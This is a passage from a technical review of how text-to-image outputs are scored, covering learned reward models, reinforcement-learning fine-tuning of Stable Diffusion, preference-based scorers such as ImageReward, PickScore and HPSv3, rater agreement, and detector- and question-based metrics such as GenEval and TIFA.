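with $\tau = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. A network that ignores the image cannot do well at this, because a "red dog" prompt is the right answer for some images and a wrong one for others. The task also gets more out of each label. Someone who marks an image as a good red dog has in effect also said that it is a bad blue dog and a bad green dog, and the network can learn from this at no extra cost. Because the rewards stay between 0 and 1, the true prompt can never get more than $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times the probability of an altered one. The second term therefore never reaches zero, and it keeps pushing the true prompt's reward up and the others down.

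This probably helps more with details when the altered prompts are close to the true one. The red, blue and green dogs differ only in colour, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix draws the number, colour, object and place all at random. The true prompt for a picture of a red dog might then be compared with "four pink clocks in the sea", which is easy to reject without checking the dog's colour. Kim and colleagues later applied the same formula to existing scorers without further training. Closely matched alternative prompts raised one scorer's average AUROC from 0.764 to 0.780, while random ones lowered it to 0.641.

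### The comparison with CLIP

Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on about 23,000 of the labelled images and kept the rest for validation. They compared it with the CLIP score by checking how often each gave the higher score to the image people preferred, out of two made for the same prompt. This test suits a model used to pick the best of several images, since it holds the prompt fixed and varies the image.

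The learned reward was more accurate than the CLIP score, both on prompts from its training data and on prompts with new objects, where it was right about 80% of the time. Either leaving out the prompt-picking task or halving the number of training images per prompt made it less accurate on both sets.

The comparison favours the learned reward, though, because it had trained on thousands of labelled images from the same generator and CLIP had trained on none. The new prompts also differed from the training prompts only in the object, which was one of five that Lee and colleagues had held back (bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf). The colours, numbers and backgrounds were the same. The 80% therefore shows that training on some objects carries over fairly well to others, for example from red dogs to red tigers, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of prompt. Lee and colleagues took the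 result as a sign that the reward might need larger and more diverse data.

### Using the reward

Lee and colleagues used the reward both to fine-tune the generator and to pick among its images. For fine-tuning, they minimised

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[-r_\phi(x,z)\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{web}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x|z)\right]$$

where $p_\theta(x|z)$ is the probability that the generator produces image $x$ for prompt $z$. The first term trains the generator to imitate images that it had already made, each weighted by its reward. An image with a reward near 1 counts fully, and one near 0 hardly counts. These were the labelled images plus 16,000 unlabelled ones. The second term continues ordinary training on 625,000 image-text pairs from LAION-5B, to keep the generator from overfitting to its own output.

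To pick images without any fine-tuning, they generated 16 per prompt with the original generator and kept the four with the highest rewards.

Nine raters then compared sets of four images for 120 prompts, half of them with new objects. In 50% of the comparisons between the fine-tuned and original generators, at least seven of the nine raters said the fine-tuned generator's images matched the prompt better. The best four of 16 images met the same threshold against four random images in 46% of comparisons. The table gives the average share of votes for each method against the original generator's ordinary output. The remaining votes were ties.

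| Prompts | Fine-tuned: better / worse | Best 4 of 16: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, familiar objects | 58.9% / 10.0% | 51.7% / 20.6% |
| Colour, new objects | 57.2% / 14.4% | 47.8% / 20.0% |
| Count, familiar objects | 69.4% / 11.7% | 67.8% / 12.8% |
| Count, new objects | 69.4% / 8.3% | 62.2% / 8.3% |
| Background, familiar objects | 53.3% / 14.4% | 47.8% / 10.0% |
| Background, new objects | 55.6% / 11.1% | 62.8% / 7.2% |

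Both methods helped in every category. Fine-tuning helped most with counting, but the generator also had the most room to improve there, so this doesn't show that the reward is especially good at judging counts. If we take the label shares at face value, four random images include about 1.4 good ones for a count prompt and about 2.7 for a background prompt. A perfect picker could therefore add up to 2.6 good images for count but only 1.3 for background. A scorer could be worse at judging counts than backgrounds and still improve counting more.

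Fine-tuning made the images look worse, although the human votes on this are unclear. Counting only comparisons where at least seven raters agreed, raters preferred the original generator's image quality in 15% and the fine-tuned generator's in 10%. But on average, more votes favoured the fine-tuned generator's quality in all six groups in the table. The reported spread was as large as 39 percentage points, so these averages are weak evidence.

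The difference is clearer in FID, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better). FID rose from 13.97 to 16.76 with the web images included, to 21.02 without them, and to 26.59 with only the human-labelled images. Including the web images didn't measurably reduce the average reward, which was 0.79 with or without them, up from 0.43 for the original generator. Training had itself pushed this score up, and nobody labelled the new images good or bad, so 0.79 doesn't show that 79% of them are good.

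Some of the fine-tuned generator's images were oversaturated or unrealistic, and some repeated an object. Images for the same prompt could also become less varied. Lee and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the oversaturation. They had asked people mainly whether each image matched its prompt, so people could label an oversaturated image of a green dog "good", which would train the reward model to score similar images highly.

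Picking the best four of 16 images from the original generator avoided most of this loss of image quality. Raters compared the picked images directly with images from the fine-tuned generator. At least seven raters preferred the fine-tuned images' match to the prompt in 20% of comparisons, and the picked images' match in 10%. On image quality, at least seven preferred the fine-tuned images in only 3% of comparisons, and the picked images in 20%. But picking requires generating four times as many images every time someone uses the generator.

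### The generator's errors are not the scorer's errors

The label shares measure how well Stable Diffusion v1.5 followed the prompts. The 34.4% for count means that it often drew the wrong number of objects. CLIP had no part in those labels and could in principle have detected every error, so the shares are not evidence about CLIP. Finding CLIP's own weaknesses requires checking, for each kind of prompt, whether it scores the good images above the bad ones.

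Lee and colleagues compare their learned reward's accuracy with CLIP's on familiar and new prompts, pooling colour, count and background within each group. The appendix splits the raters' votes by category, but those votes compare the learned reward's choices with random images, not with CLIP's choices. The paper has only one version, so no later revision adds a comparison with CLIP by category.

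A category that is hard for generators can be easy for scorers. In *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a benchmark in which people label each element of a prompt separately, generators often got quantities wrong, but quantities were comparatively easy for the automatic methods tested there to check. Those methods grade a prompt's elements individually, so the result doesn't carry over to a single CLIP cosine.

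### The missing breakdown

A few months later, some of the same researchers published the missing figures in an appendix to *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to justify their choice of ImageReward, a preference reward model trained on a much larger set of human judgements. They created new prompts for colour, count, location and composition (two different objects, such as "A cat and a dog"), had people label the generated images good or bad, and formed comparison pairs from the labels. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the labellers; guessing would give 50%. BLIP is another model trained on images and text.

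| Category | Prompts | Pairs | CLIP | BLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 38 | 804 | 82.5% | 77.4% | 86.1% |
| Location | 29 | 691 | 80.6% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Composition | 295 | 13,228 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 79.7% |
| Count | 41 | 1,154 | 66.1% | 61.6% | 73.7% |

On these figures, CLIP was clearly worst at counting and reasonably good at colour and location, so the three categories don't belong together as weaknesses. The 16-point gap between colour and count is probably too large to be chance, even with only about 40 prompts for each.

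The good result on colour is compatible with the poor one in Wang and colleagues' test, because their images contained two objects of different colours, and a single green rabbit has no second object to confuse it with. Radford and colleagues had led people to expect the poor result on counting.

CLIP's results on composition are harder to explain. It did considerably worse here than on colour, even though a bag-of-words scorer should give a lower score when a picture of "a cat and a dog" has no dog. Perhaps one clear cat raises the score enough to make up for the missing dog, or perhaps many of the bad images showed blends of the two animals. Fan and colleagues did not sort the errors by type, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

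ImageReward's advantage over CLIP also varies by category. It was about 8 points on count and 9 on composition, but less than 4 on colour. On location, CLIP led by 0.9 points, or about six of the 691 pairs, which is effectively a tie. This experiment therefore gives no reason to replace CLIP with ImageReward for checking backgrounds.

### Training on one prompt at a time

Fan and colleagues then used ImageReward to train Stable Diffusion v1.5 with reinforcement learning instead of Lee and colleagues' reward-weighted imitation. Imitation uses a fixed set of images from the original generator. In Fan and colleagues' online method, the reward model scores new images that the generator produces as it changes.

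A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it over $T$ steps to reach the finished image. Fan and colleagues treat each step as a decision and give a reward only at the end. The direction that raises the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_k\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward of the finished image and $\pi_k$ is the probability that the generator gave to the change it made at step $k$.

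The update makes every step that led to an image more likely if the image scores well, and less likely if its reward is negative. Imitation, by contrast, can only give a bad image little or no weight. Fan and colleagues also add a KL penalty for drifting from the original generator. They can't compute this divergence exactly for finished images, so they penalise the sum of the divergences at each step, which is always at least as large.

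Fan and colleagues used online training to produce a separate generator for each of four prompts: "A green colored rabbit" for colour, "Four wolves in the park" for count, "A cat and a dog" for composition and "A dog on the moon" for location. They trained a second set of generators by imitation. Each training run in both sets used 20,000 images. Eight raters preferred the online-trained generators' images overall, both for matching the prompt and for image quality. Without the KL penalty, online training on the rabbit prompt could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

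The raters did not compare either set with the original generator, so the evidence that training improved on the original is weaker. It consists of example images and higher ImageReward scores, which the training was designed to raise. In one encouraging example, the original generator tended to produce pictures related to Four Roses whiskey when given the prompt "Four roses", and after training it produced flowers. The average ImageReward score for that prompt rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on 183 DrawBench prompts together raised the average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58, while a separate automatic score for attractiveness stayed about the same (5.31 before and 5.35 after).

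One mistake for the green rabbit was a rabbit in front of a green background, so a colour error can involve binding even with a single object. For "A dog on the moon", the original generator sometimes drew the moon but put an astronaut in place of the dog.

### How much is known about background

The astronaut image is a poor test of how well CLIP judges backgrounds, because a scorer could correctly reject it just by detecting that it has no dog. Lee and colleagues' background labels are ambiguous in the same way, since labellers marked the whole image good or bad without saying what was wrong with it. CLIP's 80.6% on location is therefore its accuracy on prompts that mention a place, which may be higher or lower than its accuracy at recognising the place.

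The figure also comes from very little data. If the 691 pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, but they come from only 29 prompts and many share images. For example, five good and five bad images for one prompt make 25 pairs. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, probably much larger.

Other benchmarks provide less evidence about backgrounds than their category names suggest. Kim and colleagues included ten location prompts in theirs but did not report how the scorers did on those prompts alone. People judged 84.2% of the images good. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) has over 80,000 human ratings and 1,600 prompts written with the help of graphic designers, and it reports the accuracy of scorers by skill, including "scene". But each prompt is tagged with every skill it involves, and raters grade the overall match from 1 to 5, so a low grade on a prompt tagged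 "scene" may have nothing to do with the scene. *FineGRAIN* (2025) includes a mismatch between background and foreground among the failures it asks vision-language models to detect, so it tests a different kind of scorer.

*EvalMuse-40K* has the closest labels to those this question needs, because people judged whether an image matched the prompt's location separately from whether it matched the objects and colours. Using plain CLIP to score similarly labelled pairs of images that differ only in whether the location is right would show whether the similarity score is weak on backgrounds.

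There is stronger evidence that CLIP fails when the place is very specific. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) tested whether six open-weight generators could produce street views that resembled a particular named block. Adding street and neighbourhood names to the prompt made the images more like the real location, but the CLIP score between image and prompt was "nearly uninformative" about whether an image matched the block. Judging that match is far harder than telling a forest from a city, and most people would fail at it for a street they didn't know. CLIP therefore seems adequate for "on the moon" and nearly useless for a particular block in New York, but there is little direct evidence about the many ordinary settings in between, such as a hospital corridor or a beach at dusk.

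## Reward models trained on human preferences

ImageReward, which Fan and colleagues used to train their generators, belongs to a family of reward models that learn from people's choices between images. Lee and colleagues had asked labellers whether a single image was good or bad for its prompt. Labellers for a preference reward model usually have the easier task of judging which image for the same prompt is better. They can do this even when both images are flawed or both are fine, and nobody has to define where "good" begins. The hard part is then turning these comparisons into a score for a single image.

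### Turning choices into scores

Nearly all of these models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every image $x$ has a score $r(x, z)$ for the prompt $z$, and that the chance of someone preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A,z) - r(B,z))}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$. The model therefore predicts that people will choose A 69% of the time.

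Training fits the scores by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. Write $x_w$ for the image someone chose, $x_l$ for the one they rejected, and $\sigma(u)$ for $1/(1+e^{-u})$. Training then minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, z) - r(x_l, z)\big)\right]$$

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if they chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. If many people judge the same pair and 69% choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, so the size of the difference reflects how divided people are.

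The loss compares images only within a prompt, so adding 5 to every score for "a red cube" and nothing to the scores for "four wolves" leaves it unchanged. Training therefore produces a model that ranks images for the same prompt, and anyone who wants it to decide whether a single image is acceptable has to find a cut-off using other labels.

The formula also assumes that one scale can represent everyone's taste. If half of the raters prefer watercolours and the other half prefer photographs, the model gives a watercolour and a photograph the same score, as it would if no rater had a preference. One response is to fit a separate reward for each person, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for 631 frequent users of an image-generation app.

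### The models of 2023

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a professional data company for *ImageReward*. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts from Stable Diffusion users, and each had four to nine images. The annotators rated every image for its match to the prompt, its quality and their overall satisfaction, then ranked the images from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since nine images ranked without ties give 36 pairs. The work took two months and produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

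ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network that can combine image and text features before producing its output. A small added network turns that output into a single score, and the model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. It quickly overfitted, so Xu and colleagues froze 70% of BLIP's transformer layers. Its scores matched the annotators' preferences on 65.1% of held-out pairs, compared with 54.8% for CLIP's similarity score. The base network mattered about as much as the amount of data. A version built on CLIP reached 63.0% with about 8,000 training prompts, while one built on BLIP reached 63.1% with only 1,000.

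*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses preference data from the Discord channel of a Stable Diffusion bot. Users typed a prompt, usually got four images back, and sent their favourite to the bot for refinement. The channel's history contained 25,205 such choices by 2,659 people. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to raise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the chosen image, and lower it for the other images. Their Human Preference Score (HPS) is that similarity times 100. HPS matched the user's choice 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people trying to predict the same choices, about 33% for ordinary CLIP, and 26.1% for guessing.

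Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) also trained PickScore on users' choices. In *Pick-a-Pic*, they describe a free web app that showed users two images for a prompt they had written. Users picked one or declared a tie, and the app replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set contained 583,747 of these comparisons from 4,375 users. PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP-H, a larger CLIP, and its score is the cosine similarity between the prompt and image embeddings times CLIP's learned multiplier. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that a tie counts as half a choice for each image. If the multiplier is 100, the cap in the original CLIP, a cosine difference of 0.008 gives a predicted preference of 69% for the higher-scoring image.

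PickScore achieved 70.5% on held-out comparisons, against 60.8% for CLIP-H. Random guessing scores 56.8% rather than 50%, because a prediction earns half a point when either the user's label or the prediction, but not both, is a tie. Kirstain et al. call the result superhuman because people scored only 68.0%, but those people were friends and colleagues who didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. The test set also has only 500 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so the lead over people is weak evidence that PickScore is better. In a more practical test, raters compared images that different scorers had picked from the same candidates, and they preferred PickScore's choice over CLIP-H's in 71.3% of comparisons.

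HPS, ImageReward and PickScore were trained almost entirely on images from Stable Diffusion and its variants. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used images from nine generators, along with real photographs. It also used ChatGPT to remove style words from the prompts, because 28.5% of DiffusionDB's prompts contain "artstation", the name of an art website. Fifty hired labellers ranked the images, yielding 798,090 pairwise choices. HPSv2 uses a CLIP model of the same size as PickScore's and the same kind of loss. It reached 83.3% accuracy on its own test set and 65.7% on ImageReward's.

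Newer models have overtaken ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and HPSv2, but three of the four are still in use. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) uses ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 as baselines. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo et al., 2026) uses the same three baselines, and also uses PickScore as a reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5. Neither paper includes the original HPS in its comparison.

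### Building on a vision-language model

CLIP encodes the image without access to the prompt, so it produces the same image vector for every prompt. A vision-language model (VLM) turns the image into a series of vectors and processes them together with the words of the prompt through many layers, so what it computes about the image can depend on the prompt. With the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere", it can combine colour and shape information before reducing it to a single score. ImageReward's BLIP base already did some of this, but modern VLMs are much larger and have trained on many tasks that involve answering questions about images.

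*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) fine-tunes Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM with seven billion parameters. Its dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons of images, which include the output of 16 generators and high-quality photographs. For most of the data, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair on attractiveness, match to the prompt and overall coherence, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with very high agreement. The rest of the data came from the choices of Midjourney users.

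HPSv3 gives each image a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and treats the true score as a draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. The predicted preference averages the Bradley–Terry formula over both images' distributions:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid z) = \iint \sigma(r_1 - r_2)\, \mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1, s_1)\, \mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2, s_2)\, dr_1\, dr_2$$

A large spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so the model can make an uncertain prediction for a pair instead of fitting its mean scores to a label that may be wrong. This raised accuracy on HPDv3 only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%.

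Changing the base network made a far bigger difference, though not at every size. With the same training, CLIP reached 63.5% on HPDv3 and a two-billion-parameter version of the VLM reached 66.3%, but this smaller VLM did slightly worse than CLIP on three older test sets. Processing image and text together is therefore not enough by itself, and most of the gain came from the larger model.

There are several ways to get a score from a VLM. HPSv3 adds a scalar head, a small network that outputs a number. Another way, without adding a head, is to ask the VLM "Is this a good image of: a red cube?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small VLM on ImageReward's data in both ways. The "Yes" version predicted preferences about two percentage points less accurately but kept more of the visual skills that preference training erodes. The loss may explain part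 of the gap. It puts the two images' "Yes" probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula as scores. These can differ by at most 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer one image to the other can never exceed 73%, even for a pair on which everyone agrees.

A VLM can give its verdict in words, either by grading one image or by naming the better of two. UnifiedReward, from *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025), is a VLM trained to do both, depending on the instruction. It can also build training data by comparing pairs of a generator's images to sort them into winners and losers, grading each image, and keeping the highest-graded winner and the lowest-graded loser. Comparing pairs takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates. Finding the best of 16 images takes at least 15 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 120, whereas a scalar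 head needs only 16 scores.

Ma and colleagues compared most of these models on four test sets. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each scorer agreed with people. The aesthetic predictor scores attractiveness without using the prompt, and MPS is a 2024 model trained on ratings of several qualities.

| Scorer | ImageReward test | HPDv3 test | HPDv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
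| CLIP-H | 57.1 | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| HPS | 61.2 | 63.8 | 77.6 | 66.7 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| MPS | 67.5 | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 |

PickScore and HPSv3 outperform earlier models most clearly on the test sets that match their own training data. HPSv3 beats PickScore by 11 points on HPDv3 but by only 2 on Pick-a-Pic, and it does slightly worse than MPS on ImageReward's test. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from fitting particular raters and images better.

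### How much raters agree

People often disagree with each other, so the scores in the first column are better than they look. On a sample of 778 pairs, Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, almost exactly ImageReward's accuracy, and that two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time.

Disagreement limits the accuracy that any model can reach, but the limit is not the agreement rate itself. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer image A. Two people chosen at random agree with probability

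$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

while a model that always predicts the majority's choice is right with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. If 80% prefer A, two people agree 68% of the time, but the model is right 80% of the time. A model can thus predict a person's choice better than another person can, without seeing anything in the images that people miss. This is another reason not to read too much into "superhuman" results.

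An average agreement rate only narrows the best possible accuracy to a range. If opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement rate of 65.3% means the best possible accuracy is about 78%. If some pairs are unanimous and the rest are toss-ups, it is 65.3%. The true limit for ImageReward's test set is probably somewhere between these, so the best models in the table, at about 67%, could be close to it or about ten points short.

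Wu and colleagues report that two labellers of HPSv2's data agreed 78.1% of the time, and that a single labeller agreed with the average ranking of ten labellers 85.0% of the time. HPSv2's 83.3% is slightly below the second figure.

Agreement also depends on which images people compare. Labellers agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, an older and much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. HPSv2's accuracy on the same two comparisons was 98.8% and 72.0%. Including many pairs from generators of unequal quality in a test set therefore raises every scorer's accuracy. In best-of-n selection, all the candidates come from one generator, so HPSv2's accuracy there is probably closer to 72% than to 83%.

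Discarding disputed pairs raises agreement as well. Ma and colleagues report average agreement among raters of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2. Wu and colleagues' figure of 78.1% uses a different measure. Cleaner labels make training easier, but discarding disputed pairs removes the close calls that a picker often has to make.

Averaging over many prompts can hide a scorer's mistakes on individual pairs. Xu and colleagues had people rank six generators, and ImageReward's average scores put them in the same order. CLIP's averages put Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, although people ranked it fourth. A scorer that is wrong on a third of pairs can still compare generators well if its errors don't consistently favour one of them, but six generators are too few to rule out such a bias.

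### Two qualities in one number

Preference data records which image people chose, but not why. They may prefer an image because it matches the prompt or because it is attractive. Suppose one image matches the prompt but looks plain, and another gets an object wrong but looks beautiful. If correctness adds 1 to the first image's score and beauty adds 1.5 to the second's, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 62% of people will choose the second image, despite its error.

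Some projects told raters to put image quality first. HPSv2's guide tells labellers to prefer a clearly more attractive image even if the other matches the prompt better. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", it ranks a cat with elf ears instead of horns above a blurry, distorted image. ImageReward's guide puts image quality and harmlessness above the match to the prompt for most tasks, except when one image matches clearly better and is only slightly worse in other ways. A model that learns these rules perfectly will therefore sometimes give the less faithful image a higher score.

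On HPSv2's test set, an aesthetic predictor that doesn't see the prompt agreed with people 76.8% of the time, more often than CLIP (65.1%) or ImageReward (74.0%). Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than CLIP-H did, sometimes even when they matched the prompt less well. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the original HPS gives more weight than CLIP to beauty and less to matching the prompt. These models can still predict preferences well, but a high preference score is only indirect evidence that the image shows what the prompt asked for.

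Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that models built on CLIP and BLIP give detailed, attractive images scores that are too low. They approximate CLIP's score as

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}$$

where $I(v;t)$ is the information that image and text share, and $I(v)$ and $I(t)$ are the total information in each. If a four-unit prompt is fully shown in an image with nothing else in it, the score is 1. Adding five units of detail that the prompt doesn't mention lowers it to $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9}$, or 0.67. This is a heuristic, since CLIP computes a cosine and not a ratio of information, but it gives a plausible reason why a similarity score might favour sparse images.

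The evidence that preference models share the fault is weaker. Ba and colleagues took pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic and added a third, which a strong generator had made from a more elaborate version of the prompt. They treated this richer image as the best of the three. PickScore ranked it above the user's preferred image 75.4% of the time, HPSv2 71.6%, and ImageReward only 58.0%.

### Scoring the qualities separately

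One way to separate prompt match from beauty is to ask people about each. ImageReward's annotators rated prompt match and image quality separately, but the model trained only on their final rankings. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) does train on separate judgments. Its dataset has 918,000 choices, in which raters picked the better image separately for attractiveness, detail, prompt match and overall preference. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, MPS had the highest accuracy on ImageReward's test set (67.5%) and slightly beat HPSv2 on HPSv2's own (83.5% against 83.3%), so training on several qualities did not make it worse at predicting overall preference. Those tests don't show whether beauty influences its prompt-match score.

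For *Rich Human Feedback* (2024), raters marked the regions of an image that looked wrong or didn't fit the prompt, and the prompt words that the image didn't reflect. *VisionReward* (2024) breaks a judgement into many yes-or-no questions about an image and combines the answers in a weighted sum. Unlike a single preference score, both approaches can show where an image lost points.

Ba and colleagues use separate models to score prompt content and visual appeal. The first, ICT, estimates how fully the image contains what the prompt describes. Its training target stops rising once CLIP's similarity passes a threshold, so extra detail is not penalised. The second, HP, takes only the image as input and scores its appeal. The product of the two scores averaged 88.8% accuracy on their test, against 79.0% for PickScore. This average is misleading because the combined score was right on 100% of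 pairs that included the added third image, which it could achieve by recognising the style of the stronger generator. On the pairs that users had judged, its accuracy was 66.4%, against 74.8% for PickScore.

Kao and colleagues instead learn written rules from preferences. A VLM looks at 256 pairs, explains why people might have preferred one image, and turns its explanations into general rules. Another VLM then checks each image against every rule $j$, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a score $s_j$ between 0 and 1. The total is

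$$r(x, z) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x, z)$$

A logistic regression fits the weights $w_j$ to predict people's choices, with a penalty that sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. Further rounds add rules for the pairs that the current set gets wrong. Anyone can read the rules and see which ones an image failed. However, the weights still come from overall preferences, so the total score mixes fidelity and beauty, as the older models' scores do. Someone who cares only about fidelity would have to pick out the relevant rules.

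### Standing on a current benchmark

Multimodal RewardBench 2, released in December 2025, tests reward models on images from outside their training data. The table shows how often each scorer chose the image people preferred in the benchmark's text-to-image section, as reported by Kao and colleagues. Random guessing would match people's preference 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
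| CLIPScore | 52.6% |
| ImageReward | 53.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.6% |
| PickScore | 57.4% |
| HPSv3 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing pairs | 59.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| AutoRubric-T2I with Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, comparing pairs | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, comparing pairs | 70.8% |

The HPSv2 and PickScore rows are probably swapped in at least part of Kao and colleagues' table. On the Pick-a-Pic and HPDv3 test sets, they give HPSv2 exactly the accuracies that Ma and colleagues reported for PickScore, and vice versa.

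The reward models from 2023 are now only slightly better than chance. HPSv3, trained on over a million comparisons, only ties with Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer VLM of similar size that was not specifically trained as a reward model. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash beats every dedicated reward model in the table by at least eight points.

General VLMs do this well only when they see both images at once. When Qwen3-VL-8B graded each image separately, its accuracy fell to 26.5%, mainly because it gave both images the same grade in about 63% of pairs. If each tie counts as half right, its accuracy is 58.0%, close to what it achieves when comparing the images directly. Coarse grades may be good enough for evaluating images, but they often produce ties when the task is to pick the best one. Kao and colleagues' rules largely fix this, because a weighted sum of probabilities rarely produces an exact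 tie.

HPSv3's advantage over CLIPScore also varies with the source of the prompts. HPSv3 led by 23 points on prompts from RealUnify, one of the benchmark's five prompt sets, but on those from EvalMuse it scored 54.0% and CLIPScore scored 54.4%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 69.8% on the same prompts, so disagreement among people about the images does not fully explain the two low scores.

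## Scores that ask questions or detect objects

A preference reward model learns which images people like, so it learns prompt fidelity only to the extent that fidelity affects their choices. A second family of replacements for CLIPScore checks the image against the prompt directly, either one element at a time or with a single question to a VLM. To see how these scorers differ, suppose the prompt is "two green dogs on a table" and the generator draws three green dogs on a table.

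### Finding the objects

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks images with an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it recognises and outputs the object's name and a confidence score. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, which have labels for 80 kinds of object, and it also traces each object's outline. None of GenEval's own prompts combines a count with a colour and a position, as the example does, but its checks can be chained.

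GenEval normally accepts any detection with a confidence above 0.3. At that level, the detector tends to draw too many boxes when an image contains several objects of the same kind, such as three dogs, so Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 for counting. This increased agreement with people from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

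GenEval checks position by comparing the centres of the objects' bounding boxes. It only distinguishes left, right, above and below, so "on" has to become "above". A dog counts as above a table if the centre of its box is higher than the table's by more than a margin that grows with the size of the boxes.

To check colour, GenEval crops the image to one dog's bounding box and paints everything outside the dog's outline grey. CLIP then compares the result with "a photo of a green dog", "a photo of a brown dog" and so on, and GenEval takes the colour from the most similar text. GenEval is a replacement for CLIP similarity scores, but it still uses CLIP for this much easier task.

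The crop and the grey background greatly improve CLIP's colour naming. On prompts with two objects of different colours, its agreement with people had a kappa of only 0.01 without either step, 0.33 with the crop and 0.49 with both, compared with 0.65 between two people. This fits Wang and colleagues' colour test, in which CLIP had to name one object's colour while the other was still in view. However, an ordinary CLIP score for the whole prompt, from a larger CLIP and with the best possible cut-off, reached 0.47 on the same kind of prompt. The extra steps therefore improved agreement very little over that score, though they also provide an explanation of what went wrong.

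The final score is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{1}[\text{2 dogs}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{all dogs green}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{dogs above table}]$$

The image of three green dogs scores 0, the same as a picture of an empty street. That is fine for strict pass/fail evaluation, but selecting the best image often means choosing among several that all fail, and this score can't rank them.

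### Asking about each element

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the detector with a VLM that answers questions about the image. GPT-3 first splits the prompt into elements, here "two", "green", "dogs", "on" and "table", and then writes two questions for each. For "two", these would be "are there two dogs?", with the answer "yes", and the multiple-choice question "how many dogs are there?", with the answer "2". A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA discards any question on which the two models disagree. People who checked 1,000 of the remaining questions found only seven unreasonable.

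The VLM then answers the $N$ remaining questions from the image. If $a_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat a_i$ is the VLM's answer, the score is the share that match:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

If all ten questions survive and the VLM answers them correctly, the three green dogs fail the two about number and score 0.8.

The VLM that Hu and colleagues recommended agreed with people on 84.5% of questions. If its errors were independent, a perfect image would pass all ten questions only about 19% of the time. TIFA averages the answers, so a few errors only lower the score, but requiring a full score would reject most good images.

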